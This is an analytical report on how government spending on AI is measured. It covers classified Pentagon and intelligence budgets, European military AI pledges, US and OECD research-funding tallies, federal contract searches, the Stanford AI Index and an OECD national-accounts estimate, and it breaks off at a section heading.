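The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, estimates that the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to "AI-driven programs" since 2016. The total could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out secret programmes and those where the extent of AI use is unclear. But if the estimate includes the full budget of each programme, the AI itself could have cost far less than $75 billion.

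### What secrecy hides

The US government usually conceals what classified defence money is for but often publishes the amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a guide to classified funding, found $89.9 billion in lines labelled "classified programs" for fiscal 2025, equal to 10.6% of the Pentagon's discretionary request.

The Department of War requested $58.7 billion for classified research programmes alone in fiscal 2027, up from $37.2 billion in 2026. The $58.7 billion is 17% of its total research request and is all discretionary money, so it doesn't depend on the reconciliation bill.

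Nobody outside government knows how much of this spending is for AI. A 4% share would be about $2.3 billion, slightly more than the $2.2 billion the Pentagon lists publicly for AI research. A 20% share would be nearly $12 billion. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show that even a careful count of unclassified research could miss most of the total.

The "Classified Programs" label also doesn't cover all secret work, as the Congressional Research Service warns. For example, the largely secret $2.4 billion line for AI-enabled deterrence must be outside the $58.7 billion, because it is mandatory money and the research list shows no mandatory money under that label.

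Secrecy also makes it hard to tell which organisation gets the money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* reports that $52.3 billion of the Department of the Air Force's fiscal 2027 budget request would go to other agencies, mostly for secret intelligence programmes. Dividing the Air Force's AI spending by its published budget would therefore understate how much it is shifting towards AI.

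The magazine's table shows the department's classified request rising from $54.6 billion in 2026 to $74.3 billion in 2027, including an increase from $6.6 billion to $17.3 billion for the Space Force. These figures may overlap with the money for other agencies, so adding them could count some of it twice.

The United States publishes yearly totals for two intelligence programmes. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for strategic work by agencies such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. The law requires the government to disclose the total requested for the national programme but no further detail, according to another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025). The Pentagon publishes the military total voluntarily.

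| Fiscal year | National programme | Military programme | Combined | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $99.6 billion | Appropriated |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion | Appropriated |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion | Appropriated |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $30.9 billion | $109.0 billion | Appropriated |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion | Requested |

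The appropriated amounts come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The requested amounts come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

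The military programme's request for 2027 is 62% above its 2026 appropriation. Everything except the total is classified, so the public can't tell how much of the increase is for AI. The two programmes also leave out some relevant spending. UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*, which summarises a report by Breaking Defense, notes that the military total excludes some drone programmes whose main purpose isn't collecting intelligence.

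Adding the intelligence totals to the Pentagon's budget would double-count some spending, because the Pentagon's classified lines already include military intelligence and part of the national intelligence programme, including money for the CIA. The intelligence totals are more useful as a rough upper limit on how much the spy agencies could be spending on AI.

Congress sees more than the public does. The intelligence committees receive classified budget books that justify each national programme, so in principle they could ask for an AI total and check it. But reviewing the books takes time and security clearances, and some members have complained that classification hinders oversight. MyBaseGuide's *Budget Committee Senators Request Details on Classified DOD Budget Submittal* says that ten senators questioned why the Pentagon had sent Congress a reported $90 billion spending plan in classified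 form.

### Other armed forces

International statistics on military spending have no category for AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a main source for comparing countries, counts personnel, operations, procurement, research, construction and military aid as military expenditure. AI that a defence ministry buys should therefore be in the country's total, but SIPRI doesn't list it separately.

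NATO's figures are more detailed, but they don't show AI spending separately either. NATO divides its members' defence spending into equipment, personnel, infrastructure and other costs, and one AI project could be spread across all four. Drones that use the software would count as equipment, the soldiers who run it as personnel, and a new building for its computers as infrastructure. Rented cloud computing would probably fall under other costs, which include operations and maintenance.

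For most countries, the best public evidence is what governments have announced. The United Kingdom's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, came with more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network due in 2027 that would use AI to help connect sensors with weapons. The government also promised that year to spend more than £4 billion on autonomous systems during the current Parliament, which can last until 2029.

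The two sums add up to over £5 billion, but that total covers more than AI. The £4 billion pays for whole drones and other vehicles, and the targeting network includes communications equipment as well as software. The sums also cover different periods and may overlap.

Britain has also promised to spend at least 10% of its defence equipment budget on novel technologies each year. A yearly commitment is easier to check, but this one covers drones and other new equipment as well as AI, so the Ministry of Defence could meet it without spending any particular amount on AI.

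In 2024 France's defence ministry created an agency for military AI with a budget of about €300 million a year. The minister at the time said the military programming law for 2024 to 2030 included about €2 billion for AI. That is consistent with the agency's budget, which would total €2.1 billion over seven years.

The French figure probably comes closer than the British ones to counting AI alone, but it is only a plan, and parliament must vote the money each year. It may also omit AI that French manufacturers build into aircraft and missiles, since the ministry pays for that AI as part of the weapon. If Britain's £4 billion is divided by the length of the Parliament and compared with France's €300 million, Britain looks like a far bigger spender on military AI, but much of the gap could come from the British figure including whole drones.

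## Official tallies of AI research funding

AI research funding is easier to count than spending on AI inside weapons, because agencies award much of it to separate projects with written descriptions. There are two main kinds of official tally. US agencies report how much of their own research concerns AI, and the OECD has searched for AI terms in project descriptions from eight countries and the European Commission.

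### The American series

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates federal computing research and collects the agencies' figures. It sorts the research into 12 subject areas, including one for AI that it added with the fiscal 2020 budget. NITRD calls the programmes in that area core AI and counts the AI part of other programmes separately. In NITRD's examples, general methods for machine vision are core AI, while research on robots or on managing large datasets belongs in other areas.

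Federal agencies requested $3.316 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC)'s *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). Of that, $1.955 billion was for core AI and $1.362 billion was for AI work under other headings. NSTC did not publish the $2.8 billion request for fiscal 2026 until May 2026, a year after the president's budget went to Congress and seven months into the fiscal year.

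The full series has to be pieced together from several editions:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted or estimated | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.97 billion, without defence | | |
| 2021 | $1.50 billion, without defence | | $2.41 billion |
| 2022 | $1.7 billion, without defence | $2.55 billion | $2.91 billion |
| 2023 | $2.65 billion | $2.95 billion | $3.12 billion |
| 2024 | $3.09 billion | $2.98 billion | $3.91 billion |
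| 2025 | $3.32 billion | $4.19 billion | |
| 2026 | $2.82 billion | | |

The 2020 request comes from Federal Budget IQ (2019), which analyses federal budgets, and the 2021 request from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*.

The figure for a single year can change a lot between editions. In November 2024 the NSTC put enacted AI research funding for fiscal 2024 at $2.98 billion, and in May 2026 it put the final figure at $3.91 billion, 31% more. The newer edition includes supplemental funds, which the older one listed separately, but these totaled only $224 million for all computing research in 2024, so they account for less than a quarter of the increase.

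Some of the rest comes from agencies changing their estimates of how much research is AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, spend over $1.3 billion a year on managing and analysing large datasets. Dividing the AI part by the total gives the same share for every year within an edition: 17.8% in the fiscal 2023 edition, 30.5% in the 2025 edition and 40.3% in the 2026 edition. NIH therefore seem to apply a fixed AI intensity coefficient, which they have raised twice. The new coefficient may well be more accurate, but the second increase alone added about $130 million to their AI figure for 2024 when the data programme had hardly changed in size.

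The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, requested $1,470 million for computing research in 2026. It reported $242 million as core AI and nothing as AI under other headings, although the request included $1,001 million for electronics research, some of which could plausibly help AI.

The agencies' figures, in millions of dollars, combine core AI and AI under other headings:

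| Agency | 2023 requested | 2024 final | 2025 requested | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 559 | 1,270 | 1,117 | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 698 | 825 | 691 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department, except nuclear security | 221 | 408 | 296 | 560 | 449 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 30 | 60 | 64 | 86 | 82 |
| DARPA | 412 | 322 | 314 | 324 | 242 |
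| Other Pentagon research | 391 | 483 | 362 | 531 | 394 |
| All others | 336 | 543 | 473 | 536 | 391 |
| Total | 2,647 | 3,911 | 3,316 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

A medical agency is the largest funder in most columns. The 2026 request is 33% below the 2025 estimate but only 15% below the 2025 request. The changed coefficients affect even the comparison between the two requests.

The cuts also don't show that the administration singled out AI. It proposed cutting all NIH computing research by 41%, and NIH's AI figure fell by the same percentage, as it would with fixed coefficients. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields, core AI fell 25% from the 2025 estimate, less than the 57% drop for computing research as a whole.

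Official growth rates can also be confusing because they depend on the baseline. For 2025, the NSTC reported a 4.8% increase for the National AI Research Institutes, a group of research centres led by the NSF, from the $69 million enacted for 2024 to $72.3 million. The 2025 figure was 34% below the $110.1 million that NITRD listed as the 2024 request.

### Which defence research counts

The definition has changed since the first editions, which left out defence because, as Federal Budget IQ explained in 2019, defence agencies did not release AI budget details. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, separately put the Pentagon's AI investments at nearly $1 billion, including DARPA, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center.

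The fiscal 2023 supplement from NITRD added Pentagon research to the AI total, which raised the 2023 request from $1,844 million to $2,647 million. The new total is 76% higher than the 2021 request, but the civilian portion grew by only 23%. NITRD also revised the definitions of most of its subject areas that year, so even the civilian figures may not be fully comparable. The introduction to NITRD's AI spending page still describes the figures as "nondefense", although the page lists DARPA and the Missile Defense Agency among the agencies.

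The defence figures cover DARPA, the research organisations of the military services, the Missile Defense Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a programme for joint projects with allies, and the defence secretary's office. Coverage was incomplete at first. The Army reported no AI research for 2021 and $75.3 million for 2022, and this increase accounts for nearly half of the growth in defence AI research in 2022.

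The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office takes part in NITRD, but the notes on which agencies' funding is counted do not list it. If the figure for the defence secretary's office includes its research, the amount must be small, because that whole figure was $45.9 million in the 2025 request. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm also take part but do not have their own rows. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes that the figures exclude classified programmes.

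The totals labelled as civilian include the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The amounts are small, but a strict split between civilian and military AI would count at least some of them as military.

The NITRD figure for Pentagon AI research in the 2025 request is $676 million, a little over a third of the $1.8 billion the Pentagon said it was requesting for AI that year. The Pentagon's figure probably includes purchases and work outside its research organisations. The NITRD figure is therefore more useful for tracking military AI research than for estimating military AI spending.

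### The OECD's text search

Other countries don't file comparable reports, so the OECD tried a method that didn't rely on agencies' own judgements. In 2021 it published *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, by Yamashita and colleagues, as a trial of Fundstat, a system for analysing publicly funded research one project at a time. The study covered 13 funding databases, including those of the NIH, the NSF, the UK research councils and the European Commission.

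The OECD explains the method in *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*. The team first merged two lists of AI terms, one from a medical indexing system and one from an earlier research paper. It then used word2vec, a model that converts each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The team applied the model to the vocabulary of AI journals and selected words with numbers close to those of the original terms. It removed words that were too ambiguous, then repeated the process with words from the funding databases.

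Finally, the team divided the list into core and non-core terms. "Machine learning" is a core term because it nearly always refers to AI. "Neural network" is a non-core term because it can also refer to a network of living nerve cells. A project counted as AI-related if its abstract had at least one core term or two non-core terms. The category included both projects that developed AI and projects that used existing AI tools to produce new results in another field.

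This approach also worked for databases that were not public. The OECD could send its code to a funding agency, which would run the search and return only the results.

The team found $207 million of AI-related funding in 2001 and nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, a 17-fold increase. Some of that growth came from databases that did not cover the whole period. Among the agencies with data for a common period, funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. That is about 15% a year, compared with 17% in the full series, so the missing years distort the trend only modestly.

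EU funding doubled in 2019, which made the European Commission's programmes the largest source that year. The NSF, the UK research councils, the Dutch Research Council and Innovate UK spent the largest shares of their research budgets on AI projects, between 10% and 15% each.

The method can overcount. A hospital might win a $2 million grant to study heart disease and plan to spend $100,000 of it on sorting scans with machine learning. If the abstract mentions machine learning, the method counts the whole $2 million as AI-related, as the whole-programme rule would. Applicants may also add fashionable terms to their abstracts, which would make measured funding grow faster than the research itself.

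A fixed list of terms can also undercount AI research. An abstract about "a neural network for reading handwriting" might contain only one non-core term and be left out. The list will also miss vocabulary that researchers adopt later, which is a serious problem in AI, where terms change often. The largest gap probably comes from the choice of databases. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, named DARPA alongside NIH and the NSF as agencies whose funding had been critical to AI, but DARPA was not among the 13 sources. The sources also did not cover China.

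The OECD's summary gives no error rate from a hand-checked sample of projects, so it is hard to say whether the errors cancel out. Hötte (2022), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, studied the similar problem of deciding which patents concern AI and recommended that policymakers consider several classification methods. For grants, one could run the text search on the American programmes that agencies classify for NITRD and see where the results differ.

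The OECD has since reused Fundstat for other subjects. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) applied it to pandemic research. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) replaced the word list with a machine-learning model trained on researchers' own assessments of how their work related to the United Nations' development goals. A similar model could probably identify AI projects better than a fixed list, but the OECD does not appear to have published an AI series beyond 2019. Its newer AI investment estimates, made with the European Commission, measure a much broader kind of spending, so they don't update the earlier series.

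### Following the people

In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg propose tracing the people paid by research grants. They argue that AI is too new and too loosely defined for ordinary industry statistics to measure. When Texas applied a new industry code for AI in February 2024, it found only 298 companies with a total of 1,021 workers.

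They start with UMETRICS, a collection of university payroll and purchasing records at the University of Michigan. It covers more than 535,000 grants at over 80 campuses, which account for about 41% of federal research spending at universities. They first find grant holders who have presented at major AI conferences, then use the payment records to identify the students, staff and suppliers that their grants support. State employment records then show where those people go to work and what they earn. They are testing this last step in Ohio.

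In the first results, 3,143 leaders of NSF grants had presented at major AI conferences. Payment records linked them to over 46,000 other people, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. Many of these people may never publish a paper or file a patent, so the usual measures of research output would miss them.

The authors also estimate from public workforce data that AI research funding affects more than 36 million American workers in 18 sectors, which they consider an undercount. This second result is much less convincing. It amounts to over 700 workers for each person traced through the grants. The figure presumably includes everyone who works in broad groups of businesses that employ AI researchers, and most of those workers may have nothing to do with AI.

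The method would also miss AI researchers who don't attend the chosen conferences, and it could include attendees' grants on other subjects. Because it covers universities, it would exclude most of DARPA's contracts with companies. If former AI trainees earn more than their colleagues, grant-funded training may have given them valuable skills, or AI laboratories may attract students who would have earned more anyway. The paper also mentions privacy and the risk that universities would learn to game the measure.

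The proposal is better than the NITRD tally at showing what the money pays for. For example, the purchasing records could show how much AI researchers spend on computing equipment. The proposal is no better than the tally at producing a spending total.

### Research tallies and frontier training

The NSTC says federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". An agency that follows this policy will avoid paying for what companies already do, most clearly training the most capable models. The American tally could therefore double or halve with little change in public money for frontier training.

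Government and corporate research spending differed widely even before the current generation of AI models. The OECD's comparable group of agencies spent $2.2 billion on AI-related projects in 2018. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $20 billion of research spending that year, though not all of it was for AI. The US government's science statistics agency conservatively estimated that American businesses spent $9 billion on AI research.

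The categories don't isolate frontier work either. The OECD team sorted its projects into 21 topics under five themes, such as general techniques and medical applications, but "general techniques" could include both a mathematician's theory of learning and an attempt to build a large model. Core AI has the same problem. One item in the 2025 US request did concern leading models. The National Nuclear Security Administration wanted $30 million more, partly for computers to test other developers' advanced commercial and open-source AI systems for security risks.

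Public grants probably contribute to frontier AI mainly through the people they train. A doctoral student on an NSF grant may later join a company that builds leading models. The employment records that Lane and colleagues want to use could show how often this happens, but not how much those models cost to train.

Most of that cost is for computing, which research tallies cover poorly. US agencies requested $1,430 million for high-capability computing systems and their applications in 2026 and counted $153 million of it, about 11%, as AI. A research tally would probably also miss the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure in 2027, because all of it is procurement and operating money.

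## Contract and grant records

Purchasing records can fill part of the gap that research tallies leave, because many governments publish an entry for each contract they sign. In the United States, the General Services Administration's *Federal Procurement Data System* holds records of federal contracts above the micro-purchase threshold, a low limit meant to spare agencies paperwork. A record typically lists the agency, the supplier, a brief description of the purchase, the money obligated so far and the contract ceiling.

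Analysts search contract and grant descriptions for AI, some using a single phrase and others a long list of technical terms. The World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5, to sort 6.1 million contracts from several public databases. The resulting dataset has 17,865 AI contracts, about 0.3% of those sorted. A language model can recognise AI work described in other terms, but no method can detect it when the description gives no hint of it.

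### Three batches of federal contracts

The best-known American count uses the simplest method, which is to search contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Denford and colleagues have done this three times for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, using data from the company Leadership Connect.

| Study | Contracts took effect | New contracts | Obligated | Ceiling | Obligated share of ceiling | Defense Department share of ceiling |
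|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% | 98.9% |

Contract ceilings used to be a fair guide to spending. Agencies had committed about three-quarters of the total ceiling value in the first batch of contracts, but only about a twelfth in the newest batch.

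The Defense Department accounts for 1,319 of the 1,743 new contracts, or 76%, and nearly all of their combined ceiling. All other agencies' ceilings total only about $1.1 billion, so even if those agencies committed the full amount, the Defense Department committed at least $6.1 billion of the $7.2 billion total, or about 85%. The health department has the second most contracts, 134, with a combined ceiling of $138 million.

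Two industry categories, professional services and information, account for 98% of the spending, although many contracts have no category yet. The search therefore finds mostly engineering, advice and software. It would probably miss large purchases of chips and buildings, such as the data centres in the Pentagon's 2027 request.

### Where the $91.8 billion comes from

The average ceiling is $53 million in the newest batch, compared with $9 million in the second and less than $1 million in the first. A few very large agreements probably explain most of the increase. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. Most suppliers (87%) have only one or two contracts.

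Palantir, a data analytics company, has one of the largest known agreements. The U.S. Army announced in 2025 that it and other defence agencies could buy up to $10 billion of the company's products over a period of up to ten years. Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025) calls this Palantir's largest known contract cap. By about May 2026, agencies had obligated $414.1 million, or 4% of the cap, according to the contract tracker Federal Compass.

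Much of that $10 billion may be existing business. Washington Technology's *Palantir signs $10B enterprise agreement with Army* (2025) reports that the agreement consolidated 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones. A total of contract ceilings over several years could therefore include both the old contracts and the agreement that replaced them.

The Army did the same in March 2026 with Anduril, which makes drones and military software. According to Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026), the deal combines 120 contracts under a $20 billion ceiling and can last up to ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) reports that in January the Army moved to raise the ceiling on a contract with a Salesforce subsidiary from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion.

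These three ceilings add up to $35.6 billion, or 39% of the Brookings total, but it is unclear whether the Brookings data include all of them. The government's description of the Palantir agreement, as listed by HigherGov, refers to the company's "commercial solutions" and doesn't mention AI, so a strict search of that description for AI terms would miss the agreement.

Shared contract ceilings may also inflate spending totals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share (CSET 2023). If each company's record listed the full $9 billion, adding up the four records would give $36 billion.

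The second batch shows that a contract's ceiling can far exceed the money agencies have committed. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, found 226 contracts with ceilings of $15 million and 25 with ceilings of $30 million. Together, these ceilings total $4.1 billion, about 90% of the batch's ceiling, but agencies had not yet obligated any money under these contracts. They nevertheless took the contracts as a sign that agencies were moving from experiments to implementation.

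Ceilings are some evidence of what agencies expect to buy. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that the Anduril deal suggests the government increasingly sees the company's technology as a repeatable product instead of custom research. But an agency gives up little by setting a high ceiling and avoids having to negotiate again later, so the ceiling is weak evidence of how much the agency will spend.

### How fast spending grew

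Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966%, or nearly elevenfold, between the second batch and the third. But the third batch covers about 30 months, and the second only about 20. Agencies committed about $34 million a month in the second batch and $240 million a month in the third, about a sevenfold increase.

Even sevenfold may be too high, because contracts signed over a longer period have also had more time to accumulate obligations. If agencies sign contracts at a steady rate and commit money to each one evenly over time, the total grows with the square of the period, so 30 months would give 2.25 times as much as 20 months. On that assumption, the real increase would be a little under fivefold. Agencies often commit a large sum at signing, so the real increase is probably between fivefold and sevenfold if the dates are right.

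The dates may be wrong, because the 2024 study describes its new contracts as covering only the year to August 2023, and TIME used the same period in reporting the results. The $675 million may also include the first batch's $261 million. The 2024 study lists 657 Defense Department contracts, which can't all be new because it found only 489 new contracts across the whole government. It also gives obligations of $383 million for new contracts in the two main industry categories, which fits better with a total of $414 million, the amount left after subtracting the first batch, than with $675 million.

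| Assumption about the second batch | It covers 20 months | It covers 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All $675 million is new | 7.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Only $414 million is new | 11.6 times | 7.0 times |

The table shows the increase in monthly obligations under each assumption. Sevenfold is a reasonable central estimate, but the series is also consistent with a fourfold or twelvefold increase.

GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) reports $5.6 billion of AI contract obligations over those three fiscal years, with growth of only 6%. This total is so much larger than the second Brookings batch that it probably includes many contracts whose descriptions never say "AI". If so, some of the growth in Brookings' figures could come from agencies starting to apply the label to work they were already buying. However, GovWin's data stop in September 2024, and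 actual spending could have surged in the following 18 months.

### The AI Index

The Brookings search also leaves out grants. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes them and estimates that the US government put $20.4 billion into AI between 2013 and 2024. Grants account for $15.9 billion of that and contracts for $3.9 billion. The remaining $650 million or so went through other transaction agreements, which let agencies buy outside the normal purchasing rules.

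The military share of federal AI spending is much smaller when grants are included. In 2024, the Defense Department provided 74% of the money in contracts and other transaction agreements, but only about 2% of the money in grants. Grants totaled $5.1 billion that year, compared with $0.8 billion for contracts and other transaction agreements, so the department's share of the combined total works out to about 12%. The Brookings figure of 98.9% differs because it is a share of contract ceilings, while the 12% is a share of obligations, including research grants.

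The AI Index uses a more careful search than Brookings. According to Stanford HAI, the team started with core terms from the OECD's 2021 study and added related words, much as the OECD had done. It searched the records for these terms, then used two language-processing models to score how likely each matching award was to concern AI. People then checked the awards that scored below 20% and all the high-value tenders.

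Even after a careful search, the total depends on how much of each award is counted. The Stanford HAI report for 2025 put American AI contracts and grants at about $25 billion for 2013 to 2023. The 2026 edition gives $14.6 billion for the same years, even though it also includes other transaction agreements. The 2025 report counted all the money in an award if any of its payment records mentioned AI, while the 2026 edition counts only the money committed after AI is first mentioned.

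Suppose a university won a $10 million grant for cancer research in 2015 and added a machine-learning task in 2022, when $2 million remained. The old rule would count all $10 million, including the $8 million spent before the project involved AI. The new rule would count only the remaining $2 million, which is better but still includes any money spent on ordinary laboratory work.

This probably helps explain why the Index exceeds the government's own research tally. Its shares for 2024 imply about $2.1 billion of AI grants from the health department and $1.9 billion from the National Science Foundation. The agencies reported $1.3 billion for the NIH, part of the health department, and $0.8 billion for the foundation. The two sources may also use different years and cover different programmes, but a gap this large suggests that many of the grants are only partly about AI.

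The contract totals disagree too:

| Count | Period | Average obligations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, contracts and other transaction agreements | 2024 | $0.8 billion |
| GovWin | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | $1.9 billion |
| Denford and colleagues, newest batch | September 2023 to March 2026 | $2.9 billion |

The later period could explain part of the difference between the first row and the last. Stanford's stricter counting rule could explain more, because it leaves out money that agencies committed before a contract included AI.

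### European contracts

The AI Index finds about $3.7 billion of AI contracts in Europe between 2013 and 2024. The United Kingdom accounts for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Spending rose quickly at the end of the period, with Germany making 40% of its commitments in 2024 and the United Kingdom 28%.

The European figure of $3.7 billion excludes grants, so it is not comparable with the American total of $20.4 billion. The closest American equivalent is the $4.6 billion in contracts and other transaction agreements, but it is still a poor match because the American figures are obligations, while the European ones are award values, which for many long-term agreements means the ceiling. Dividing by population gives about $23 a person for Britain and $14 for the United States, but the gap probably reflects differences in the records more than differences in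 how much AI each government buys.

Coverage also varies within Europe. EU law requires governments to publish contracts above certain values in a shared database, Tenders Electronic Daily, and some countries publish smaller ones as well. Those countries will seem to have more AI contracts and a lower typical value. This may partly explain why the median contract is almost $1.1 million in Denmark but under $500,000 in Germany, which has 611 contracts. The British data leave out Northern Ireland, which doesn't offer the team bulk downloads of its records.

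Britain's total for 2013 to 2023 doubled between editions, from $568 million to about $1.1 billion, while the American total fell by two-fifths. The reason for the British increase is unclear. The 2025 edition converted currencies at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling.

According to the 2025 edition, defence made up only 0.8% of the European contracts in 2023, compared with 75% of the American ones. European armies do spend less on AI, but the gap is probably smaller than that. EU law lets governments keep sensitive military purchases out of the shared database, so the records are a poor source on military AI spending in Europe. Notices from the Chinese military have a similar problem.

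### What searches miss and wrongly include

Public records leave out secret contracts. They usually show the company that signed with the government, so a search can miss an AI firm that works as a subcontractor on a missile or a ship. AI work on rented cloud services is just as hard to find.

The Government Accountability Office's April 2026 report on AI purchases gives several examples of AI that a search of contract records could miss. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that the agency hadn't asked for. The Department of Veterans Affairs ordered medical software with AI features from a catalogue of pre-negotiated prices. The records of such purchases could easily describe the software and leave out the AI.

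Agencies also bought AI by unusual routes. The Air Force developed a chatbot with help from a nonprofit, the Wright Brothers Institute, through an arrangement meant for transferring technology. Officials at the federal disaster agency used an existing contract to get a generative AI planning tool because a new contract would have taken too long. In such cases the original contract may not mention AI, so an analyst would also have to search the later orders.

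One AI system can involve several records. The auditors had to examine 44 contracts and agreements to review 13 AI purchases in depth. Three of the 13 systems had shut down by February 2026, so any money left under their contract ceilings may never be spent.

Pricing also makes the records harder to interpret. Companies offered the Army targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the offers. If it had accepted, the fees might have appeared under the vehicle's name and far exceeded many contracts that do mention AI. Army officials on another project said government buyers often consider the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

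Most civilian agencies have to publish an inventory of how they use AI, which analysts can compare with the contracts they find. The Defense Department, which accounts for almost all of the contract ceiling, doesn't have to, so analysts can't check its contracts this way. The underlying data also have faults. GAO (2025) found that only about half of the agencies it reviewed confirmed certifying their procurement data. For grants, an earlier audit found that 49 agencies had failed to report to the public spending database, leaving out over $5 billion of outlays in fiscal 2022.

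Searches also find contracts that have little to do with AI, because the letters "AI" can be part of a company's name. In the first Brookings batch, AI Solutions had the most contracts, with 69 of the 472, and AI Signal Research had the highest contract value. Some of their contracts may have matched only because of the name. If so, the first batch's totals are too high and later growth looks smaller than it was.

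A count can also include a broad contract because a small part of it involves AI. A cybersecurity purchasing agreement came first in ExecutiveGov's list of the biggest federal awards involving defence AI in fiscal 2025, ahead of Palantir's $10 billion deal. Cybersecurity companies use AI, but much of what an agency buys from them is ordinary security work.

It is hard to say whether the missing contracts outweigh the wrongly included ones. Totals based on contract ceilings probably overstate AI spending by a lot, because a few broad agreements can add tens of billions of dollars. Totals based on obligations could be too high or too low. Researchers could test this by reading the full documents for a random sample of contracts, including ones whose descriptions don't mention AI, and counting how many involve AI.

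Very little of what the searches find is clearly frontier AI. The most direct example is the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies, which pay for adapting and using advanced AI in the department. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. The ceilings total $800 million, less than 1% of the Brookings ceiling. These records don't include the companies' own spending on training.

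## Estimates built from national accounts

Research tallies and contract searches start from individual projects, so they miss any AI that a project's description doesn't mention. Another approach starts from totals that statistical offices publish, such as a country's yearly spending on software, and estimates how much of each total is AI. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a method for the OECD and the European Commission. The method produced the estimate of €257 billion of AI investment in the European Union in 2023.

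### How the calculation works

The method takes ten kinds of spending in each EU country, multiplies each one by an AI intensity coefficient, and adds up the results:

AI investment = total spending × AI intensity coefficient

Most of the spending data come from national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. The coefficients come from several other sources.

| Spending | AI intensity coefficient | EU result for 2023 |
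|---|---|---|
| Pay of computing specialists | University places on courses with AI content, divided by the number of specialists with degrees | €101.3 billion |
| Computer hardware, software and databases, telecoms equipment | AI patents divided by computing and communications patents | €95.4 billion |
| Research and development | Average of AI's share of all patents and its share of all publications | €33.4 billion |
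| Organisational know-how, brands and design | AI's share of all patents | €22.9 billion |
| Company training | AI's share of all patents | €3.7 billion |
| Pay of university teachers | AI's share of degree programmes | €0.3 billion |

In Germany, for example, AI accounted for 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of publications, an average of 8.8%. The paper's result of €10.8 billion therefore implies total German research investment of about €123 billion. Using patents alone would have given an estimate of €3.1 billion, and publications alone €18.5 billion. The paper does not show that the two shares should be weighted equally.

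The patent coefficients assume that AI's share of the products on sale matches its share of patents, and that customers buy AI products in the same proportion. If 15% of software patents concern AI, the method treats 15% of software spending as AI spending.

This method works worst in countries with few patents. Lithuania had more AI patents than computing and communications patents, which is possible because the two categories use different definitions. Its coefficient is therefore 1.33, and its estimated investment in AI software is €1.7 billion, more than the roughly €1.3 billion it invested in all software. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents, so their estimated investment in AI software and computers is zero.

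The spending data have problems too. France and Germany have almost the same coefficient for software, but the result is €18.9 billion for France and €6.1 billion for Germany. France has the smaller economy, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two statistical offices value software that organisations write for themselves.

### What counts as public

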